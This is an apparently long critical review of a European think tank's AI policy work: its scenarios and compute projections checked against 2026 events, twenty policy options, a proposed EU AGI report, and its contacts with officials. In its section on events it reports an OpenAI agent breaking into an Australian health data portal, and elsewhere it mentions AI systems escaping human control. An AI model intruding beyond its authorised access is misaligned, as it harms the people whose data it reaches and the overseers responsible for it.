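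The numbers have problems too. For the largest training run of each year, CFG starts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, its figure for the model Grok 3. In Take-off this grows 3.5-fold a year, with a damping factor of 0.9 because power and chips become harder to get. Suppose growth is 3.5-fold in 2025 and each later year's factor is 0.9 times the previous one. Then the largest run in 2028 would use

4.6 × 10²⁶ × 3.5 × 3.15 × 2.835 × 2.55 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

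In the story, the leading models of 2028 took over 10²⁹ FLOP to train, at least 2.7 times the projected figure. Even without damping, the projection reaches only 6.9 × 10²⁸. The story assumes more than fivefold growth, which would give over 2.9 × 10²⁹, so it is inconsistent with the projection.

The most explosive scenario also has compute growing more slowly than it already was. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and CFG's background page gives four- to fivefold. CFG chose its rates partly to match the 3.4-fold growth it took from AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress whose *Compute Forecast* covers a leading American company.

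A second projection uses RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks on which a strong reference solution scores 1. CFG puts the best score at 0.75 in 2024 and expects it to reach 1.21 by the end of 2025 in the Take-off scenario. But it also says scores in this scenario rise by 0.2 to 0.25 a year.

CFG warns that the comparison between scenarios matters more than any single figure, and the order of the scenarios is sensible. But CFG also wants governments to pair scenarios with quantified projections that "can directly inform decision-making", and these figures are not good enough for that.

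### The stories against events

In the Plateau scenario, AI progress stalls by late 2026 for lack of data and money. Neither shortage had stalled progress by December 2026. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects, and the best agent matched a human professional on 2.5% of them. A year later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for its new model. Developers may still be short of new internet text, but if so, they have found ways around the shortage.

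There is also little sign of the funding drought. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to $740 billion in total capital spending for 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. Investors have become nervous, and Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) describes a sharp fall in technology shares in November. A drought may therefore still come, but it would follow the gains in capability that Plateau ruled out.

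Big AI now looks outdated in one respect. In Silicon Blackmail, AI systems still cannot come up with promising scientific hypotheses in 2027 or 2028, but in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

The faster scenarios matched events more closely. In Take-off, companies hold back their strongest models in 2027. According to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI already have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. An incident resembling the one with Diplomacy's rogue agent also occurred, more than a year earlier than in the scenario. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports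 that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health data portal in June 2026, with minor direct effects. The political response was much weaker than in the scenario. Six countries and ten companies signed a Paris declaration on AI safety in November, but The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that it has no deadlines and that neither the US nor China signed.

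So the end of 2026 looks like a mixture of the Take-off and Diplomacy scenarios, but without the diplomacy that the second one describes. This is not a serious flaw in a set of scenarios, and the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* warns that the real future will contain elements of each of its own. But it matters for the policy work based on CFG's scenarios, because they have no probabilities attached, so Plateau counts as much as any other.

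The British scenarios also leave out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test policies against them. CFG's stories include European policy, such as in Diplomacy, where the EU sets up a "CERN for AI" and reserves 35% of its gigafactories' compute for safety research. This makes the stories livelier, but it is hard to test a policy against a scenario that already includes it.

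### Twenty options for Europe

In April 2026, CFG used the scenarios to choose policy options for *AI Preparedness*. CFG began with over forty ideas, many from a report its researchers had written with RAND Europe and several universities. Seven CFG staff members separately rated each idea from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty, and judged how it would perform in each scenario. They also said how confident they were in recommending each idea and picked their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options and arranged them under three headings.

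| Heading | Very urgent | Urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Unify EU capital markets; hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay; create zones with fast permits for data centres | Found ARPA-style research agencies; remove national barriers to using AI; protect tax revenue if AI replaces workers |
| Defend | Deploy AI-powered cyber defence; fund research to harden models against misuse | Build high-security data centres; use Europe's role in chip production as leverage; support online deliberation and public AI skills; reduce dependence on others for energy, materials and security; make European industry an essential partner for AI companies |
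| Lead | Fund basic research on AI safety | Simplify digital rules; promote the EU's code of practice; create a CERN for AI; develop ways to verify AI agreements; form partnerships with countries such as Japan and Canada; launch joint scientific programmes |

The middle column shows the six options that CFG rates most urgent in its summary and scorecards. CFG's conclusion also lists six, but replaces hiring experts and hardening models with simpler digital rules and leverage over chips.

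The code of practice is a voluntary set of commitments on transparency, copyright, risk assessment and cybersecurity for developers of general-purpose AI, and most of the leading companies have signed it. CFG wants the Commission to promote the code's safety section abroad and persuade other countries to accept compliance with it in place of separate rules. CFG rates this as politically easy and simple to carry out. It calls the code critical in the Big AI and Diplomacy scenarios, valuable in Plateau and Arms Race, and a foundation for stricter measures in Take-off.

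The scenarios support some of these ratings better than others. The rating for Diplomacy has the most support, because governments acting in a hurry after the Nova incident would need a text to start from. In Plateau, the code could encourage more careful releases, but in Decentralised Mayhem the developer is careful and outsiders break its safeguards anyway. "Critical" seems too strong for Big AI, since companies willing to leave Europe over its regulations can also abandon a voluntary code. In Arms Race, the most dangerous work moves into secret government data centres, where a commercial code has little force.

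Take-off is the most awkward scenario for promoting the code, because the code already appears in it. Europe makes the code more lenient towards open-weight models, and terrorists later use such a model to design their virus. Spreading the code would do little good if it became that weak. Promoting it is still worthwhile because it takes so few resources, but it would not achieve much on its own.

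**Unified capital markets.** CFG rates this as very urgent, politically unlikely and difficult. The EU would harmonise its insolvency laws, financial supervision and market rules so that money could move freely to young technology companies. According to CFG, EU pension assets were about 32% of GDP in 2022, compared with 142% in the US, and EU funds put 0.018% of their assets into venture capital, compared with 1.9% for US funds. Multiplying these figures puts pension funds' venture capital investment at about 0.006% of GDP in the EU, or roughly €1 billion, and 2.7% in the US. CFG acknowledges that harmonisation alone would not close this gap, because the rules on what pension funds may invest in matter just as much.

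The case for more capital is strongest in the Big AI scenario, where Europe does well only if it can pay for a competitor to the American companies. In Diplomacy, more capital would give Europe more to offer in negotiations. In Arms Race, it would help Europe pay for its own capabilities, although both superpowers have started their state projects by the end of 2026.

In Take-off, the leading companies automate nearly all their research by summer 2028, little more than two years after CFG's report. A reform that needs 27 governments to change their insolvency laws might barely have passed by then. CFG considers the reform least urgent in Plateau, the scenario that would give it enough time to work. The option is robust in the sense that it would be useful in every scenario, but Europe might not be able to adopt it in all of them.

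### What the scores can show

CFG wrote the scenarios, drew up the options and scored them. Outsiders had commented on the scenarios, but nobody outside CFG took part in the scoring. An option also had to be valuable in several scenarios to make the list, so a robust rating for all twenty was to be expected. The seven scorers were colleagues who share the same assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that a policy would work.

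The scores show what these seven people would do first. They rated the CERN for AI, the programme's main project, as less urgent than hiring experts or funding safety research through existing channels, which is some sign that they scored honestly.

The robustness notes are less reassuring. CFG warns that a measure can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another, but it names no scenario in which any of the twenty would do harm. For the data centre zones, it mentions elsewhere that too much public investment in compute could bring poor returns and a political backlash. Plateau is the obvious place for this to happen, and the note for Plateau just calls the zones valuable. (CFG's defence would be that the zones mainly attract private money, which limits the loss to taxpayers.)

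CFG describes the options as "suggestions, not prescriptions" and the scores as indicative. Seven informed opinions are enough to support a list of options worth considering. But CFG also tells governments not to cherry-pick from the list, since each missing part would weaken the rest. The scoring cannot support this much stronger claim, because CFG admits that its method ignores how the options depend on one another. No government is likely to adopt all twenty, so officials will have to choose, and they would do better to judge each measure on its own evidence than on its place in the package.

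## The call for an EU report on AGI, and the work with officials

In December 2025, RAND Europe published *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which asked the President of the European Commission to order an official report on how Europe should prepare for AGI. Four of the paper's eleven authors (Juijn, Janků, Özcan and Reddel) were at CFG. The rest came from RAND, where Maximilian Negele works, and from several universities and research institutes. The paper argued that the EU should not begin with a list of policies. CFG published its twenty policy options four months later.

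It reviews about 300 sources, none later than November 2025. The argument has three premises: AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, it could redistribute power in the world, and Europe is not ready for it.

### When AGI might arrive

According to Negele and colleagues, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, and the amount of training data 3.6-fold. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a gain of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8, or roughly 3-fold, a year. These gains multiply because better algorithms get more out of each unit of compute, so "effective compute" grows about 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. Three more years at that pace would multiply it by more than 3,000. The growth in data is not a separate factor in this calculation because developers use the compute to process the data, but a shortage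 of data would reduce the benefit of extra compute.

By late 2024, AI training already used most of the good text on the internet. Negele and colleagues think reinforcement learning offers a way round this shortage of new text. A model attempts a hard problem many times, a separate program checks the answers, and the model learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts, which in effect become new data. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code or mathematics. They admit that the skills may not transfer well, so an assistant trained on American tax returns might struggle with European ones.

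They consider electricity the other main constraint. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. They still expect training runs of 10²⁹ FLOP before 2030, which they call roughly 1,000 times today's largest. The scenario study gives a figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, which would make the increase about 220 times. That is still enormous, but two publications from the same programme should agree on the size of today's largest training run.

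Growth in inputs cannot say when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows how much effective compute it needs. The authors claim only that they found no clear bottleneck. For dates they turn to forecasts:

| Forecast | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as of late 2024 | 25% by 2027 | 50% by 2031 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | 25% by the early 2030s | 50% by the 2040s |
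| Expert judgements combined by Epoch AI in 2023 | 25% by 2030 | 57% by 2050 |
| Mathematical models combined by Epoch AI in 2023 | 8% by 2030 | 27% by 2050 |

These numbers give no strong reason to single out the 2030s. The combined judgements put 25% of the probability before 2030 and 32% in the following twenty years. If those 32 points are spread evenly, the decade from 2030 to 2040 gets 16%, less than the few years before it. The forecasters were also predicting different things. Metaculus asked about a system that can also control robots, and Epoch AI about AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Negele and colleagues describe their window as one plausible scenario and not a precise forecast, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

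Two prominent forecasts from late 2026 fall before the window opens. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029, as The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October. His co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg's "Minimal AGI" may be a lower bar than the paper's definition, and both men work for a company that gains from excitement about AI. But Negele and colleagues point out that company leaders see the next models early and were comparatively good at anticipating past jumps. After the progress of 2026, "or even earlier" looks like the most important part of their estimate.

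Von der Leyen, whom they were addressing, already expected faster progress than they did. Negele and colleagues note that in a 2025 speech she recalled that people once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

### What AGI could do to the balance of power

The economic argument is that the number of people who can work currently limits growth, and that this limit would disappear if machines could do all the same work more cheaply. A country with AGI could outgrow its rivals and decide who else may use the technology, and on what terms. Negele and colleagues write of a world divided into "AGI-makers and AGI-takers".

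In war, AGI could direct huge numbers of autonomous weapons and decoys, and it could speed up military research so much that an enemy has no time to adapt. Some analysts compare this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a technologically superior coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army within weeks. Critics reply that Iraq's troops were also badly trained and led. The fear of losing such a race may itself be dangerous, since a government that expects to fall behind might skip safety tests, sabotage a rival's data centres or, at the extreme, start a preventive war. Power could also pass to terrorists, to AI systems that escape human control, or to a small group that uses loyal AI systems to stage a coup.

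Economists disagree widely about the size of the effect. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expects AI to add only 1.1 to 1.6% to GDP over ten years, while others predict growth of well over 10% a year. They also differ on whether AI is a "normal" technology, which spreads slowly because organisations take time to change. However, Acemoglu's estimate is for AI in general, so it gives at least as much reason to doubt that AGI will arrive as to doubt that it would have large economic effects.

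The call for an EU report on AGI accepts that neither explosive growth nor a military revolution is inevitable. Its argument requires only that AGI *could* shift power, which is hard to deny. That possibility would be a poor basis for spending hundreds of billions of euros, but it is enough to justify a six-month study.

### Europe's position

The third premise has the most evidence. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI compute, compared with 75% in the United States and 14% in China. Negele and colleagues advise caution with these shares, which come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20% of AI supercomputers and over-represents government machines. Since much of Europe's known capacity is public, the true European share could well be lower.

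EU start-ups received about 6% of the more than $35 billion invested in AI start-ups worldwide in the first half of 2024. That figure covers only six months and is now dated. Industrial electricity cost 158% more in the EU than in the US in 2023, and permits for a new data centre take about four years.

European models trail the best American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months. In practice, "European models" means those of one French company, Mistral, whose best model scored 75.3% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 88% for a leading American model. The authors argue that even a short lag is commercially devastating, because OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year by June 2025 while Mistral expected $60 million. But OpenAI also had a famous product and far more capital, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the revenue gap comes from the lag.

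Governments are also poorly informed. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, started with £100 million. The EU AI Office, which must enforce the AI Act across a much larger market, started with €46 million. France has brought existing institutes together under one name, and Germany has no equivalent. Negele and colleagues think this is the easiest weakness to fix, because Europe has the experts and mainly lacks the political will to hire them.

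Finally, they find that EU strategies are split among many departments and depend on money that may not come. InvestAI, the EU's investment initiative, aims for €200 billion, of which only about €7 billion is new public money.

### Why ASML and the single market give limited leverage

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on computer chips. Nearly every advanced AI chip depends on them. In principle, Europe could threaten to withhold machines or repairs in order to secure access to foreign AI.

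Negele and colleagues see four obstacles. ASML relies on American technology, including its laser division, so Washington has a say in what it exports. Europe depends on the US for security, cloud services and energy, and could expect retaliation in any of these. Pressure on China would also invite retaliation and encourage it to build its own machines sooner. And export controls are mainly a national matter, so the Dutch government would have to agree to any that Brussels wanted. The threat is real, but carrying it out would do Europe serious harm, so it is more useful for deterring an attack on Europe's interests than for extracting favours.

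The EU's other asset is its market of 440 million consumers. Companies often adopt EU rules worldwide because separate versions of a product cost more, and most leading AI developers have signed the EU's code of practice. The paper also predicts that rising training costs will make American companies more dependent on foreign customers. But governments may restrict exports of AI once they regard it as a military asset. A Biden-era rule, since revoked, put limits on chip sales to 18 EU member states, many of them NATO allies.

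By June 2026 Juijn was more pessimistic. He told Science|Business that American providers will have little reason to keep serving Europe if compute becomes very scarce. This is the better argument while the shortage lasts, because a company that can sell all its capacity at home loses little by leaving a market with stricter rules. If supply catches up with demand, the need to recover training costs should matter more again.

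### The AGI Preparedness Report

Negele and colleagues modelled the proposed report on the Draghi Report, the 2024 study of EU competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission. They want von der Leyen to appoint a lead author with both technical credibility and the highest political standing. The author would report directly to her but write independently, with a small team that includes people from frontier AI companies. Some of them might earn several times a normal EU salary. Draghi had both qualities in economics, but it is less obvious who would have both in AI.

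*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* gives the new report three questions:

- How can Europe gain economically from AGI while remaining sovereign? This includes whether it needs frontier models of its own, and which uses, such as defence, require full European control.
- How can it prepare its institutions and societies for rapid change? The lead author would have to say how governments can pay for welfare if wages, and the taxes on them, shrink.
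- How can it strengthen international stability, security and shared prosperity? Options range from a market-led approach to a global pause or a single international AGI project.

The lead author would finish the report within about six months and present the results at a dedicated event to the European Council, the body of national leaders. Presenting to the Council makes sense because member states control defence, intelligence and much of tax policy, so the Commission could not act on a good part of the report.

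### Is another report the right answer?

One objection is that there is no agreed definition of AGI. Negele and colleagues distinguish four milestones at which people might declare it reached: when AI matches humans at AI research, at science generally, at all cognitive work, or at physical work too. They reply that these can be seen as points on a spectrum, probably reached in roughly that order, and that officials need to understand the term because everyone uses it. This explains the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. In their questions for the lead author, they suggest a more practical approach, which is to tie emergency decisions to observable events, such as AI systems working alone on month-long tasks. A government could act on such events without deciding whether the system counts as AGI.

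The more serious objection is delay. A year after the Draghi Report, the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations, or 11.2%. The authors acknowledge this figure but give three reasons for a report anyway. Mistakes would be expensive, and Europe may get only a few chances. AGI would affect so many policy areas that separate measures could work against each other. Technical details also matter, because a change in how developers build AI can make a large investment pointless.

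These are good reasons for studying the expensive and irreversible decisions first, but they are weaker for cheap measures such as hiring experts, which the paper describes as a matter of political will. The programme also did not wait for such a study before setting out options, since Janků, who co-wrote the paper, was the lead author of the April 2026 report with the twenty options, according to Brussels AGI Collective's *Future-Proofing Europe*.

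The delay has strengthened the objection. If von der Leyen had agreed at once, the report could have been ready in June 2026. If she ordered it in December 2026, it would arrive around June 2027, half a year before the end of the period in Legg's forecast. A plan that takes years to implement would then come too late for the fast scenarios it is mainly meant to address.

The Commission does not seem to have taken up the proposal by the summer of 2026. CFG mentioned no such decision when it announced the move to Arq, or in the account of the AI programme in its July 2026 annual report, although it had every reason to publicise one. In June 2026 the Commission did propose a Cloud and AI Development Act, meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Negele and colleagues wanted an overall plan before large investments of this kind.

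### Closed briefings

CFG says that it gave "regular private briefings to senior policymakers" in the European institutions and national governments, but its public descriptions of them are vague. In the final grant report on Manifund, Lingard writes that the team took officials from the Commission, member states and international organisations through the five scenarios and discussed what each would mean for their policy areas. The team then used the officials' questions when updating the scenarios. Lingard gives no names, dates or numbers.

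Somewhat more is known about two invitation-only discussions. CFG's *Roundtable lunch discussion on A.I. industrial policy* describes a lunch in a hotel near the Commission's headquarters, where professionals from the public sector, industry, universities and civil society discussed what a CERN for AI should build, who should govern and join it, and how to share the benefits. The page is undated, but the lunch took place after von der Leyen's July 2024 proposal.

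CFG's *Roundtable* describes a meeting on the geopolitics of AGI held on 30 September, probably in 2025, when work on the AGI paper was under way. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may share what they heard but not who said it. Participants discussed Europe's shortage of compute and talent, whether regulation was enough, and how taxes and education would have to change. CFG reports that they agreed the next two to three years would be decisive. This is very close to what the programme was about to publish, and CFG's summary records no dissent, so it is hard to tell how much the officials present contributed.

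Public registers can confirm only some of these contacts, because a briefing for policy officers below management level would not appear in them. According to the European Commission's *Transparency register* page, commissioners, their cabinets and all managers must publish their meetings with interest groups. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* explains that this duty was extended to all managers in December 2024, which added about 1,100 officials.

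CFG gives more detail about its other programmes' contacts with officials. Its annual report mentions a meeting between the biotechnology team and the cabinet of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis, and its policy plan lists seven countries whose officials the climate team briefed. On AI, CFG says only that it engages policymakers "at political and technical levels". The one named contact in the European Parliament is Eva Maydell, a member of the centre-right European People's Party, whom Petropoulos and colleagues thank for input or feedback on their blueprint for a CERN for AI.

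### Public events

The clearest records of officials meeting the team come from panels and conferences. CFG's *Panel* page lists Christiane Höhn, who headed the analysis and research unit at the Council of the EU, alongside Reddel, Robert Trager of Oxford and Sabine Demey of the Belgian research centre imec. They debated how industrial policy could help Europe build its own AI, including through a CERN for AI. On 11 December 2024, officials CFG does not name spoke at its *Flagship Event* on long-term decisions about new technologies.

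A workshop with the news outlet Euractiv followed on 30 January 2025, according to an announcement posted by the European Commission. The questions listed on CFG's *Workshop* page were mostly about the mission, funding and governance of a European AI Research Council. On 3 November 2025, the Brussels think tank CEPS held a conference on European AI (CEPS, *Final Conference*, 2025). The programme (CEPS, 2025) lists Petropoulos on a panel with Andrea Glorioso, a policy officer in the Commission's employment department, and speakers from Google, EY and the labour-market data company Lightcast. The panel was to discuss how AI changes organisations and what this means for workers.

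The team also spoke at evening meetups in Brussels that were open to anyone who registered. On 14 October 2025, Özcan and her CFG colleague Fabio Marinello presented the scenarios at *AI Futures*, run by BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people for work on AI safety. Two people who co-wrote the AGI paper were due to speak at BlueDot Impact's *Brussels AI Safety Meetup* on 23 February 2026, for which 47 people had signed up. Janků was the speaker at an evening on the policy options on 2 June, which had 34 sign-ups. These meetups probably helped to build a community around the subject in Brussels, but they are not evidence that the team had access to officials.

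### Citations in EU documents

When CFG announced the move to Arq, it said that "official EU strategies" had cited its research, but it did not name them. Its annual report gives one example, the Commission's 2025 *Strategic Foresight Report*, which CFG says referred to some of the thinking on labour from the five scenarios. CFG had also submitted evidence for that report (*Response to the European Commission's call for evidence*, 2025). The example is modest, because a foresight report describes long-term trends and commits the EU to very little, and a reference to ideas about labour does not mean that the Commission adopted a CFG proposal.

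CFG also claims in its policy plan that it helped put the CERN for AI on the EU's agenda. But von der Leyen had raised the idea in July 2024, two months before CFG published the first of its two reports on the subject. The reports may well have kept the idea on the agenda and made it more concrete.

### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* appeared on 11 June 2026, after the move to Arq, and is not a CFG publication. Juijn and Petropoulos wrote it with other researchers, think-tank staff and investors, all in a personal capacity. It is written as a short novel that runs from the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to March 2031, with an epilogue set in 2034.

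One character in *Europe 2031* works at the Commission and cannot persuade her bosses to take AI seriously, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026). In the scenario, the US comes to dominate AI for office work and China comes to dominate AI for machines. The US rations Europe's compute, American AI companies buy European carmakers and turn their plants into robot factories, and mass job losses lead to another eurozone crisis. *Europe 2031* recommends that Europe concentrate on energy, chips, data centres and robotics, and form a coalition with countries such as the UK, Canada and Japan. It also recommends letting American cloud companies build data centres in Europe in return for guaranteed access.

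Juijn told Science|Business that Europe should assume that "by default, we have lost that competition" to build the best large language models. Two years earlier, he was lead author on a plan to match the leading companies' infrastructure by 2026.

Science|Business covered the scenario at length and fairly sympathetically, but called its picture of Europe's future "incredibly bleak". It also questioned the bargain with the cloud companies, since it was unclear how a foreign provider could guarantee European control of data. The Commission had written that American "sovereign cloud" services remain subject to foreign law and possible disruption. This is a serious problem because the scenario has Washington using compute as a weapon, yet its proposed remedy depends on American promises. The best reply is that Europe would at least have the chips on its own territory, and Juijn presents the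 arrangement as a stopgap while Europe builds its own cloud industry.

In a more favourable column in Semafor, Tom Chivers called the project "pretty alarming". He had turned the scenario into prose, so the column is not an independent verdict.
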